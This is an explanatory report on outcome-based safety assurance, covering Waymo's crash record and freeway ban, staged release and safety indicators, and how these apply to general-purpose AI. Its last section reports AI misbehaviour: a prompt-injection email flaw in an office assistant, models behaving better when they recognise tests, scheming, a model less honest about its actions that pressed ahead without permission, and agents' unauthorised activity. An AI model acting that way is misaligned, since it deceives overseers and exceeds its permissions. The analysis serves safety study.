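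So few deaths are expected that a single disputed case matters. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts every crash involving contact with its car, regardless of fault, so its rule would include this death, although Dallas is not yet among the cities it compares. The rule is sensible for thousands of injuries, where such cases average out, but it is much less informative for three deaths.

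Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. These simulations cannot include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

### Positive risk balance

The industry says a self-driving car has a "positive risk balance" if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would in comparable conditions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) credits the idea to a German source from 2017, the year a government ethics commission there reported on automated driving. People usually apply the comparison to deaths, but it can also cover injuries and damage.

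Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this is necessary but far from enough. He and Widen, a law professor, argue that an acceptable car must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards, meet regulators' limits on particular risks, and satisfy ethical and equity concerns. Three cases show how their list and the simple balance can lead to different conclusions.

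Total deaths can fall while deaths among pedestrians rise. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 on foot each year, and that driverless cars would kill 30 in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, so the balance would be positive, but pedestrian deaths would double. Setting a separate limit for each group of road users would prevent a fall in one group's deaths from offsetting a rise in another's. Waymo's own figures show no such shift, because injury crashes involving pedestrians have fallen by 93 per cent, more than the total.

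Risk can also be concentrated in one area. Koopman (2024) notes in his slides that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Whether that 15 per cent is disproportionate depends on how much of their driving robotaxis did there. Waymo now publishes its mileage by small map squares, so outsiders could calculate its crash rate in each district. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman says he expects such hot-spots to damage public trust regardless of who was to blame.

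In November 2025, the Austin school district listed 19 occasions on which Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses, once with a pupil still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five more after a software update meant to prevent them. Waymo then issued a recall, but a year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, was asking whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after the supposed fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

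Illegally passing a school bus adds nothing to the injury rate until a car hits a child, so the safety balance stays positive. Taking the whole fleet off the road would send its passengers back to human drivers, who have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, and that is a good argument against a ban. But a regulator can also compare the fleet with the same fleet without the fault, which might mean keeping the cars away from school-bus routes at certain hours. By that comparison, Koopman and Widen are right to treat a known, avoidable fault as unacceptable whatever the average injury rate.

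Koopman (2023) objects that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, speeders and people without seat belts. Suppose that drunk drivers drive 2 per cent of the miles and cause 30 per cent of the deaths. Everyone else then has a death rate per mile 29 per cent below the average. A driverless car 20 per cent better than average would have a positive risk balance but kill 12 per cent more people per mile than sober drivers do.

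The objection matters most when the margin is small. If sober drivers caused serious injuries at half the average rate, Waymo's three crashes would still be about 90 per cent fewer than the 29 expected from sober drivers. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, addressed a related objection, that the average includes people driving old cars. Waymo reports that its injury claims were 92 per cent below those of all drivers and 90 per cent below those of people driving recent models.

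Waymo's researchers defend the ordinary average because they want to know how their cars change road safety as it is, drunk drivers included. They add that nobody can calculate a reliable rate for sober drivers, because how far people drive while drunk is unknown. The ordinary average suits a town deciding whether to replace much of its traffic, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a rate that excludes drunk drivers.

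Some people also object to using averages while a system is still on trial. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier describes the objection that a drug company cannot escape the rules on trials by saying its patients would have died of cancer anyway. The opposing argument is that delay leads to more deaths. In a RAND model that Waymo cites, releasing slightly better cars early prevents more harm than waiting for excellent ones. Schneier finds both sides compelling. RAND's result holds only if the early cars are better than human drivers, which nobody can show from road results before release.

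Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case whose main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. It treats the cars' safety record as a later check and does not claim that the record proves them safe enough.

### The California freeway ban

In November 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway trips and in June recalled 3,871 cars. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents in the federal filing, six of them in Phoenix.

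After a software update, the cars were back on freeways from late July. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more entered closed lanes. Waymo tightened the limits on where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic so that officers could clear debris.

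On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the closed lanes. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, but it stopped freeway trips nationwide and on 19 November filed a new recall covering closed lanes.

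Waymo's comparison with human drivers could not have shown this fault, because it leaves out freeways and, even on surface streets, would record nothing until a car hit something. Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash risk of up to 24 per cent per entry. A regulator who could act only on an injury rate would have had to wait for somebody to be hurt. The department acted on repeated behaviour that was plainly dangerous to people working on the road, after two attempts to correct it had failed.

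Good results on city streets were also poor evidence of safety on freeways. The cars had encountered roadworks before, but according to the June recall filing, they might drive through freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the filing.

### What the law asks for

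Legislators and regulators have mostly chosen a mixture of results, evidence about design, and supervision after release.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; the government consulted on draft safety principles until September 2026 | A stated result, judged by driving behaviour before release and by monitoring afterwards |
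| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026; the UK government expected it to take effect in early 2027 | A safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in use |
| US federal crash-reporting order and recalls | In force | Crash reports, and correction of safety defects |
| California permits | In force, with new powers since April 2026 | Permission to operate, which the state can restrict until a company corrects a fault |

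The British Act comes closest to requiring a specific safety result. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and must make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. "Careful and competent" is already the legal standard for judging a person's driving, as the UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. This standard is stricter than positive risk balance, which uses average human driving as its benchmark, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

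The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) rejects for now some people's request for a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to confirm such a figure, local crash records are unreliable, and the minister must decide before the results exist. The government's draft therefore lists ten principles about behaviour and design, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to emergency services. Officials would measure safety outcomes each year after release. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

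The government reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible but depends on the choice of tests. The first principle covers roadworks, so an examiner could have found Waymo's fault by sending a car towards a coned-off freeway lane, but would have missed it by testing only on ordinary streets.

The draft also addresses two of Koopman's objections. Under its terms, makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, though it doesn't define "disproportionate", and any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That benchmark is fairer than the average driver, but it requires the kind of data that Waymo says it lacks in America.

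The UN regulation requires the same general level of safety but relies more on the manufacturer's organisation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that it was adopted on 24 June, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the adopted text as number 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told delegates in March that the regulation depended more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point about a companion regulation, which sets no single measure of performance. Britain intends to use the UN rules when it approves vehicle types and to add its own test of safe and legal driving.

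In the United States, NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Because it does not require mileage, the reports provide the crash counts that a performance-based requirement would use, but not the miles driven needed to calculate a rate. Recalls follow Koopman and Widen's principle, since a company must correct a dangerous defect however good its average safety record is. California also requires permits. According to Freedom Bunker, rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operation and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the freeway ban is lifted. This condition requires evidence about the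 cars' behaviour but does not set a crash rate they must meet.

### Whether the service suffered

Across Waymo's fleet, mission performance has grown alongside safety performance. The company now provides over half a million trips a week. In November 2025 California let it operate in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added more cars, but an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling.

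However, a growing fleet can hide worse service for each passenger, because total trips do not show how long each one takes. Waymo has twice stopped using freeways for safety reasons, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* predicts that the latest pause will change routes, journey times and possibly prices. After a car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo suspended its service there and restricted driving in heavy rain elsewhere. These precautions make the service less useful, but that loss would shrink if Waymo could show that its cars reliably recognise cones and deep water.

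The cars also stop when they should keep moving. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that they halted in traffic and caused gridlock during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In Miami, one braked at the edge of its permitted area and blocked a motorway entrance for 45 minutes. Understanding AI found that nearly all of Waymo's own mistakes in the crashes it studied were overcautious in this way.

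Such stops endanger people as well as delay them. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not yet qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway and neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

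## Keeping the safety claim true after release

Waymo found out how its cars behave at freeway roadworks by running them on freeways. This illustrates the "chicken-or-egg dilemma" that Topcu and colleagues describe, in which wide use requires assurance but complete assurance requires wide use. They want makers to verify a design provisionally, release it, keep checking the assumptions behind the verification, and revise the design when one of them fails.

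Makers usually keep a safety claim true after release by releasing the system in stages. They start with little exposure and increase it each time the system meets the threshold for that stage.

### Releasing a system in stages

Airlines have worked this way for decades when flying twin-engined aircraft far from any airport. If one engine fails over the ocean, the aircraft has to reach land on the other, so the FAA limits how many minutes away a suitable airport may be. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* ties this limit to the engines' record. One way to get approval requires the aircraft type to first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in service worldwide. Its engines must have shut down in flight no more than 0.05 times per 1,000 hours for a limit of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that.

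The loss of both engines is the accident to prevent, but it is far too rare to measure in 250,000 hours. The FAA instead counts shutdowns of a single engine, which are usually harmless and happen often enough to count (about 12 times in 250,000 hours at the loosest limit). The limit is stricter for longer diversions. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the remaining engine has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing during a two-hour diversion. At 0.02, it has about a 1-in-17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. These figures assume that the engines fail independently, but bad fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could stop both. An airline whose own engines exceed the limits has to look for such common causes.

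A manufacturer can also get approval before the aircraft has any service record by providing more evidence from design and testing. Under the FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements*, it must then report and resolve every relevant problem for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. For twin-engine aircraft, these duties continue until the engine shutdown rate is low enough and the FAA considers it stable.

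The delivery vehicle could follow a similar plan. Suppose its safety case includes two claims: the detector detects a pedestrian late no more than once per 100,000 kilometres, and one late detection in 1,000 causes a serious injury. Together they give the permitted rate of one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. Reviewers would count late detections from recordings, because the vehicle cannot report a pedestrian it never detected.

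| Stage | Exposure allowed | Indicator | Threshold | Action if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 vehicles, each with an attendant; 100,000 km in total | Late detections | 4 | Stop every vehicle until the maker has found and fixed the cause |
| 2 | 100 vehicles without attendants, at up to 15 km/h; 3 million km | Late detections | 42 | Return to stage 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 vehicles, added gradually, at up to 25 km/h; 300 million km | Serious injuries | 2 within any block of 30 million km | Return to stage 2 |

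A vehicle whose rate of late detections exactly matched the claim would have about one in stage 1 and 30 in stage 2. It would have about a 1 in 50 chance of crossing each threshold by bad luck. A vehicle with ten times as many late detections would have a 1 per cent chance of getting through stage 1. Based on the safety case's figures, such a vehicle would seriously injure 0.01 people on average during that stage, compared with 30 if the maker had gone straight to 300 million kilometres.

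The early stages cannot test the claim that only one late detection in 1,000 injures anyone seriously, because they produce only about 31 late detections. If the true figure is one in 100, the vehicle will probably pass both stages and enter stage 3 ten times as dangerous as the limit allows. It then has an 80 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within 30 million kilometres, typically after two serious injuries. Staging limits the harm from the maker's mistake but does not prevent those injuries. The threshold is also strict enough that a vehicle exactly at the limit has about a one-in-three chance of crossing it during the 300 million kilometres. Its maker would then have to withdraw most of the fleet unnecessarily.

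### Indicators and the claims they check

The count of late detections, together with its threshold, is a safety performance indicator, a measurement engineers use during operation to check that a claim in the safety case still holds. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning behind these indicators and then looked for weak points in it.

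If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator stays below the threshold. For example, the delivery vehicle's detector might be late to detect one pedestrian in ten on unlit streets, and the indicator would hardly change if few people walked there at night.

UL 4600 requires makers to track both lagging indicators, such as injuries, which reveal a problem after it has caused harm, and leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, which can reveal it beforehand. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes would be a good leading indicator.

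When an indicator crosses its threshold, the maker looks for the cause and decides how far to restrict the system. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering speeds to closing off part of the operational domain to grounding the fleet. The maker may also have to correct the software or the safety case. How quickly the maker must act depends on the size of the fleet as well as the increase in risk, because 10,000 vehicles encounter a fault a hundred times as often as 100 do.

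The standard lets the maker set its own safety thresholds. It contains no pass-or-fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to Underwriters Laboratories, the organisation behind it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case must define what "safe" means in it. This lets one standard cover very different machines, but a maker could choose thresholds so lax that its vehicles will never cross them. A regulator that wants a particular safety result therefore has to set the top-level limit itself.

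Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list eleven ways the approach might fail. For example, the road may be too varied for any set of indicators, the warning may come too late, or the restriction may not prevent the accident. They propose that makers monitor the indicators themselves, looking for injuries that no leading indicator predicted, thresholds crossed again before anyone had finished analysing the last crossing, and corrections that did not stop a problem from recurring. Waymo's first software update for closed lanes would have counted as a failed correction. These checks make it harder for a company to treat each incident as a separate surprise. But the first check reveals a gap in the indicators only after somebody is hurt, and Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme on a fleet.

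### From a missed threshold to a revised risk

Crossing a threshold shows that a safety claim has failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose a way to calculate the change in risk. They are concerned with "practical drift", in which operators relax a precaution to save time, see nothing bad happen, and relax another. Each step looks harmless, but together they use up the safety margin.

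In one example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway's centre line at 25 knots, at dusk, on a wet surface and in poor visibility. A neural network estimates its position from sensor images. If something obscures the runway markings, the aircraft can stray too far from the centre line (the hazard) and run off the side (the accident to prevent). A safeguard should then disengage the network, with emergency braking as the last resort.

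The calculation has five steps:

1. **Initial estimates.** The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so Denney and Pai put its reliability at 75 per cent. They also assume that the markings are obscured in 5 per cent of taxi operations.
2. **Indicator.** They allow at most 2 failures to disengage the network in 10 operations under these conditions.
3. **Measurement.** To get more aircraft through, operators let the network stay in control after larger position errors than the safety case allows. Engineers keep counting failures by the original definition and find 4 in 10 operations.
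4. **Revised estimates.** Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42, or 71 per cent. The four failures also mean that the markings were obscured at least four times, which raises that estimate from 10 in 200 to 14 in 210, or 6.7 per cent.
5. **Revised risk.** With these figures, the probability of running off the runway rises from 16 to 24 per million operations, or 1.49 times.

The risk is still categorized as "low", so a regulator looking only at categories would miss the increase. When operators in the example also delay the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 240 per million. Perhaps no aircraft will have left the runway by then, so the injury or accident count would be zero, and the operators might take that as proof that their changes were safe.

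The figures are illustrative, and some would mislead a real operator. The indicator is stricter than the test results justify, so a safeguard that performed exactly as it had in the tests would cross the threshold nearly half the time. Most of the 49 per cent increase comes from the higher estimate for obscured markings, and less of it from the relaxed safeguard.

The calculation also counts the other six operations as successes for the safeguard, even though it assumes that the markings were obscured only four times. If only four operations needed the safeguard, it failed in all of them, and the risk rose about 1.7 times. If all ten needed it, the markings were obscured every time, and the risk rose about 2.1 times. An operator would have to record every time the safeguard was needed, as well as every time it failed. Denney and Pai's prototype software also uses only average estimates in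 the risk model. They plan to include the uncertainty around those averages, which is large after ten operations.

Other researchers use "dynamic assurance" for systems that trade safety margins against function while they operate, like the convoy vehicle that closes the gap when it detects that the road is slippery. Denney and Pai instead calculate risk between missions, over the life of a fleet, to check that it still matches the risk the regulator approved. They keep the worst credible outcome as the basis for the design, and warn that trade-offs made during operation can start the drift. The warning is fair when operators improvise, but less convincing when the safety case already contains the rule for the trade-off. The convoy vehicle drifts only if somebody loosens that rule or the friction estimates get worse, and an indicator could detect either change.

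### One assurance case for an aircraft's whole life

Anderegg and Ferrell propose basing aircraft approval on measurements like these. In their performance-based, through-life assurance case, the applicant and the regulator would use the same argument about safety outcomes before approval and throughout the aircraft's service.

The applicant writes the argument and monitors performance to check that the argument still holds. If the applicant develops a variant, such as a cargo version of an air taxi, it reuses the parts of the argument that still apply and adds a branch to cover the differences. The regulator uses the FAA's safety continuum to decide how rigorous its oversight should be. It can use the same argument to approve the design and to supervise the aircraft in service. Anderegg and Ferrell present monitoring as a complement to compliance checks, so the regulator would keep those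 checks.

In their companion paper, Ferrell and Anderegg divide the work among companies in the supply chain. The aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for the whole case, and suppliers write smaller cases that fit inside it. Any company that modifies the aircraft must check that the safety measures it relies on still work. They say companies currently make such changes without critical safety information from the original manufacturer. For instance, a shop that fitted the delivery vehicle with a taller parcel locker might not know that the locker blocked a sensor the pedestrian claim depended on.

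This establishes who is responsible for each part of the argument. A regulator that adopted the proposal would still have to decide how much service experience is enough, which thresholds are strict enough, who may see the data, and when to withdraw an approval. UL 4600, the standard whose approach Anderegg and Ferrell extend to aviation, cannot settle these questions because it leaves whoever writes the safety case to decide how much risk is acceptable.

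### What regulators and courts would have to supply

Incident reports are useful only if regulators also know how much the system is used. FAA rules for long twin-engine flights require monthly reports that give engine shutdown rates, flight hours and the number of flights, with a list of operators. A manufacturer with a good record may report quarterly, which takes less work. The American order on driverless-car crashes does not require companies to report mileage. Companies that consider their mileage a trade secret, because it shows where they do business, could report it to the regulator in confidence.

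Independent access to data is harder to arrange. In the staged release above, the maker's own staff decide what counts as a late detection, and the whole plan depends on their count. At 15 kilometres an hour, the 3 million kilometres of stage 2 would produce 200,000 hours of video, which would take one person about a hundred years of full-time work to watch. Software would have to pick out the moments when a person was near. The inspectorate would need its own software, because the maker's software might miss the same people the detector does. Few town inspectorates could do that today.

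Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than it looks, because the inspectorate needs the recordings, not the network's design. Ferrell and Anderegg likewise want companies to disclose which safety measures depend on one another while protecting proprietary information. The privacy of the people recorded may be the bigger problem. Topcu and colleagues note that merely storing such data creates a privacy risk, whatever the reason for collecting it.

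Regulators also need rules for when a software update invalidates earlier evidence. UL 4600 requires makers to record the product version for each measurement and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft go further and specify which problems the manufacturer must track after a change. If a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft type without needing a new engine certificate, it may, with the FAA's permission, track problems only in the systems it changed. With a new engine, it must again track every problem with the engine installation.

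That works because engineers can say which parts of an aircraft have changed, but retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once. A town might accept the old evidence for the brakes and an unchanged monitor, but require the new detector to repeat stage 2. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 30,000 kilometres a year would cover the 3 million kilometres in about four days, while a fleet of 100 would need a year. The rule would briefly delay a large company but might ruin a small one. It might be fairer to let small makers use recorded drives for part of the test than to let them skip it, which would expose people to unproven software.

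Somebody also has to work out which claims an update affects. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, cite research showing that engineers mostly do this by hand, sometimes with no record of how the evidence connects to the claims. They built software to automate the work and tried it on the safety case for an underwater vehicle. The nine practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. It is unclear whether the benefits justify this expense. Habli (2020), a safety researcher at the University of York, warns that safety-case methods face a crisis of legitimacy without trustworthy evidence that they work and are worth the cost.

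A regulator that finds a problem must be able to restrict the system quickly. If the 10,000 vehicles develop a fault that causes one serious injury per 10 million kilometres, they will seriously injure someone every 12 days. A three-month inquiry before any restriction would allow seven or eight injuries. The regulator could avoid this delay by agreeing the thresholds and restrictions in advance, as in the table, so that the restriction takes effect before the inquiry. This is also easier for a small regulator, but it gives the maker a stronger reason to undercount. California's ban on freeway trips shows the value of being able to restrict only part of a service, since Waymo's cars could continue to serve city streets.

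A small regulator can be the first to allow a new technology. Flight Safety Foundation's *Closing the Gap Between Approval and Assurance* (2026) reports that Rwanda published the world's first performance-based drone regulation and had regular flights beyond the operator's sight at national scale long before any other country. But noticing a slow rise in the flights' accident rate takes different skills from approving them, and it requires analysts as well as a good rule.

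Liability law has to settle who pays when the system injures somebody while its maker is still learning. Topcu and colleagues leave open who is responsible when a machine and a person both contributed to an accident. They also ask whether exempting makers from liability would weaken the pressure to build safe vehicles and encourage them to game the standards. It probably would, since a maker that doesn't pay for injuries has less financial reason to slow down. But full liability may keep small companies out, and a maker that expects its records to be used against it in court will be reluctant to record near-misses. Compulsory insurance that pays the injured person without proof of fault would reduce that reluctance and put a price on the risk of each stage.

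Compensation does not answer the objection that the people at risk never agreed to take part. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of an experimental vehicle's trip. A National Academies report on drones says that risk-averse regulation had prevented far more useful missions than it had allowed, but that the new aircraft also posed new risks to people on the ground.

Staging keeps those risks small. Suppose stages 1 and 2 both take place in one suburb of 10,000 people, and the vehicle passes both despite being ten times as dangerous as permitted. Each resident would have had about a 1-in-32,000 chance of serious injury. Many people would accept that for cheaper deliveries. But staging also concentrates the risk on the first suburb, while every later town benefits from what the maker learned there. The maker also has an incentive to choose a place whose residents are unlikely to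 complain.

Individual consent is impossible on a public street, and people do not give it for learner drivers either. An elected council can consent on residents' behalf if it knows the size of the risk, can choose the streets and can end the trial. This consent is weaker than a patient's in a drug trial, because residents who voted against the vehicles are still exposed to the risk.

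## Whether the approach carries over to general-purpose AI

A delivery vehicle has one job on streets a town can choose, whereas a large language model can write a poem, mark an essay and repair a computer program within a minute. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. They turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, which let it carry out tasks in many steps. Judging such a system by its results requires five things that a driverless taxi service has, at least roughly: a limited operational domain, countable harms, a human benchmark, software that stays the same long enough to build up a record, and tests in which the system behaves as it does in use.

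### A limited job and a harm to count

Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to answer customers' emails and refund lost parcels. The agent can only read orders and issue refunds of up to $50. Wrong refunds show up in the accounts, and the company knows how many wrong refunds its human clerks used to make. After 30,000 refunds without a mistake, the rule of three puts the error rate at no more than 1 in 10,000. For a job this narrow, judging by results works much as it does for vehicles.

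The model inside the agent has no such limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that the hazards of a general tool depend on what people do with it. A model that rewrites a text may be helping a foreign student or a plagiarist, and it may have no way to tell which. They argue that because one model supports many applications, it needs more assurance than any single application does, though that assurance is harder to obtain. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, finds that the difficulty starts even earlier, when engineers decide what counts as the system. They may draw the boundary too tightly and overlook risks they are responsible for, or draw it too widely and have to answer for things they cannot control.

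Many of the harms are also hard to count. Participants in the American workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* (2025) agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. Bad medical advice to someone who never sees a doctor appears in no record. Even for visible harms, calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, as a crash rate requires mileage, and exposure is hard to measure for agents because their tasks can last seconds or days. According to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how much work the agents did.

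Attackers also make the refund agent's clean record less reassuring. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it. Ordinary customers don't write such emails, so 30,000 correct refunds are no evidence of how the agent would handle one, and an attacker who found the right wording could use it against every copy of the agent. Delivery vehicles face less of this risk, because hardly anyone searches for street layouts that will make them crash.

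The human benchmark is also available only for particular jobs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody certified, so the comparison can show only that the new system is no worse. That may be enough for a system that does a refund clerk's job, but no person does everything a general-purpose model does, or works as thousands of copies with identical faults.

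### Software that changes within weeks

Lee and colleagues add that a company building on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. The refund agent could earn its record with one model on Monday and be running on another by Tuesday. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers can also accidentally weaken a model's protections when they retrain it for a special purpose.

Newer models are not always safer, so one model's good record can be a poor guide to its successor. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to press ahead without asking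 permission.

Heavy use makes up for some of this. If a model handles 10 million similar tasks a day, about seven hours without a particular harm would show that the harm occurs less than once in a million tasks, provided that someone would notice it at once. Rare and serious harms take much longer to test for. To show that agents break into an outside computer less than once in 10 million hours of work, a developer would have to run 10,000 copies day and night for 125 days without a break-in. A newer model may replace the one being tested before then. OpenAI was already testing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra.

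### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models had become more aware of being tested, and that they misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned a test. Training meant to reduce hidden misbehaviour also increased this awareness.

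This weakens test scores as evidence because a better score can have two causes. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the developer measures

(1 − *a*)*r*.

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 tasks in ordinary use (*r*) and recognises half the tests (*a*), the measured rate is 1 in 200. If the next version has the same *r* but recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1 in 1,000. This looks like a fivefold improvement, but the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use. Running more tests makes the measured rate more precise without removing the bias. The developer could correct the rate by dividing it by 1 − *a*, but *a* is uncertain because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

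The consequences would be worst if a model were scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes as hiding its abilities and aims while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. But a model that has merely learned to be more careful in situations resembling a test produces the same error.

Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders should also not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, since the model might otherwise learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Measuring behaviour in real use, which worked for diesel cars, avoids some of the problem of models recognising tests, but with an agent it can put other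 people's computers and money at risk.

### What safety training costs

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call any resulting loss of ability an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which settles the question before anyone has measured it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a better definition. If *J* is a model's score on reasoning tasks, then

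tax = max(0, *J* before safety training − *J* after it),

which can be zero.

The best-known measurements are in *Safety Tax* (2025), which used models that other researchers had trained to reason step by step. That training had made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. *Safety Tax* retrained one of them, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, separately on two sets of safety examples. Training on SafeChain, whose examples contain reasoning about whether to help, lowered average reasoning accuracy by 7.09 per cent. Training on DirectRefusal, whose examples are plain refusals, lowered it by 30.91 per cent but made the model safer than SafeChain did. Two other models, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO, each lost about 15 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after training on DirectRefusal.

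A fourfold difference between two sets of examples suggests that much of the loss comes from how developers teach safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the explanation that safety training disturbs a model more than it needs to because people or other models usually write the examples, in a style unlike the model's own. When the researchers rewrote the examples to suit the model, safety was maintained and average reasoning accuracy was higher than after ordinary training, by 30.2 per cent with DirectRefusal and 21.2 per cent with another set, R1-ACT. Accuracy fell further the less the examples resembled the model's own writing. The gain with DirectRefusal is about as large as the loss in the earlier experiment, but the figures come from separate studies, so they don't prove that rewriting the examples eliminated the loss.

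*SAVeR$^2$* aims to avoid the tax altogether. Its method first trains a model to reason about safety, then selects practice requests of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that pass automatic checks. The definition at least makes the aim testable, because the trained model has to score as well as the original.

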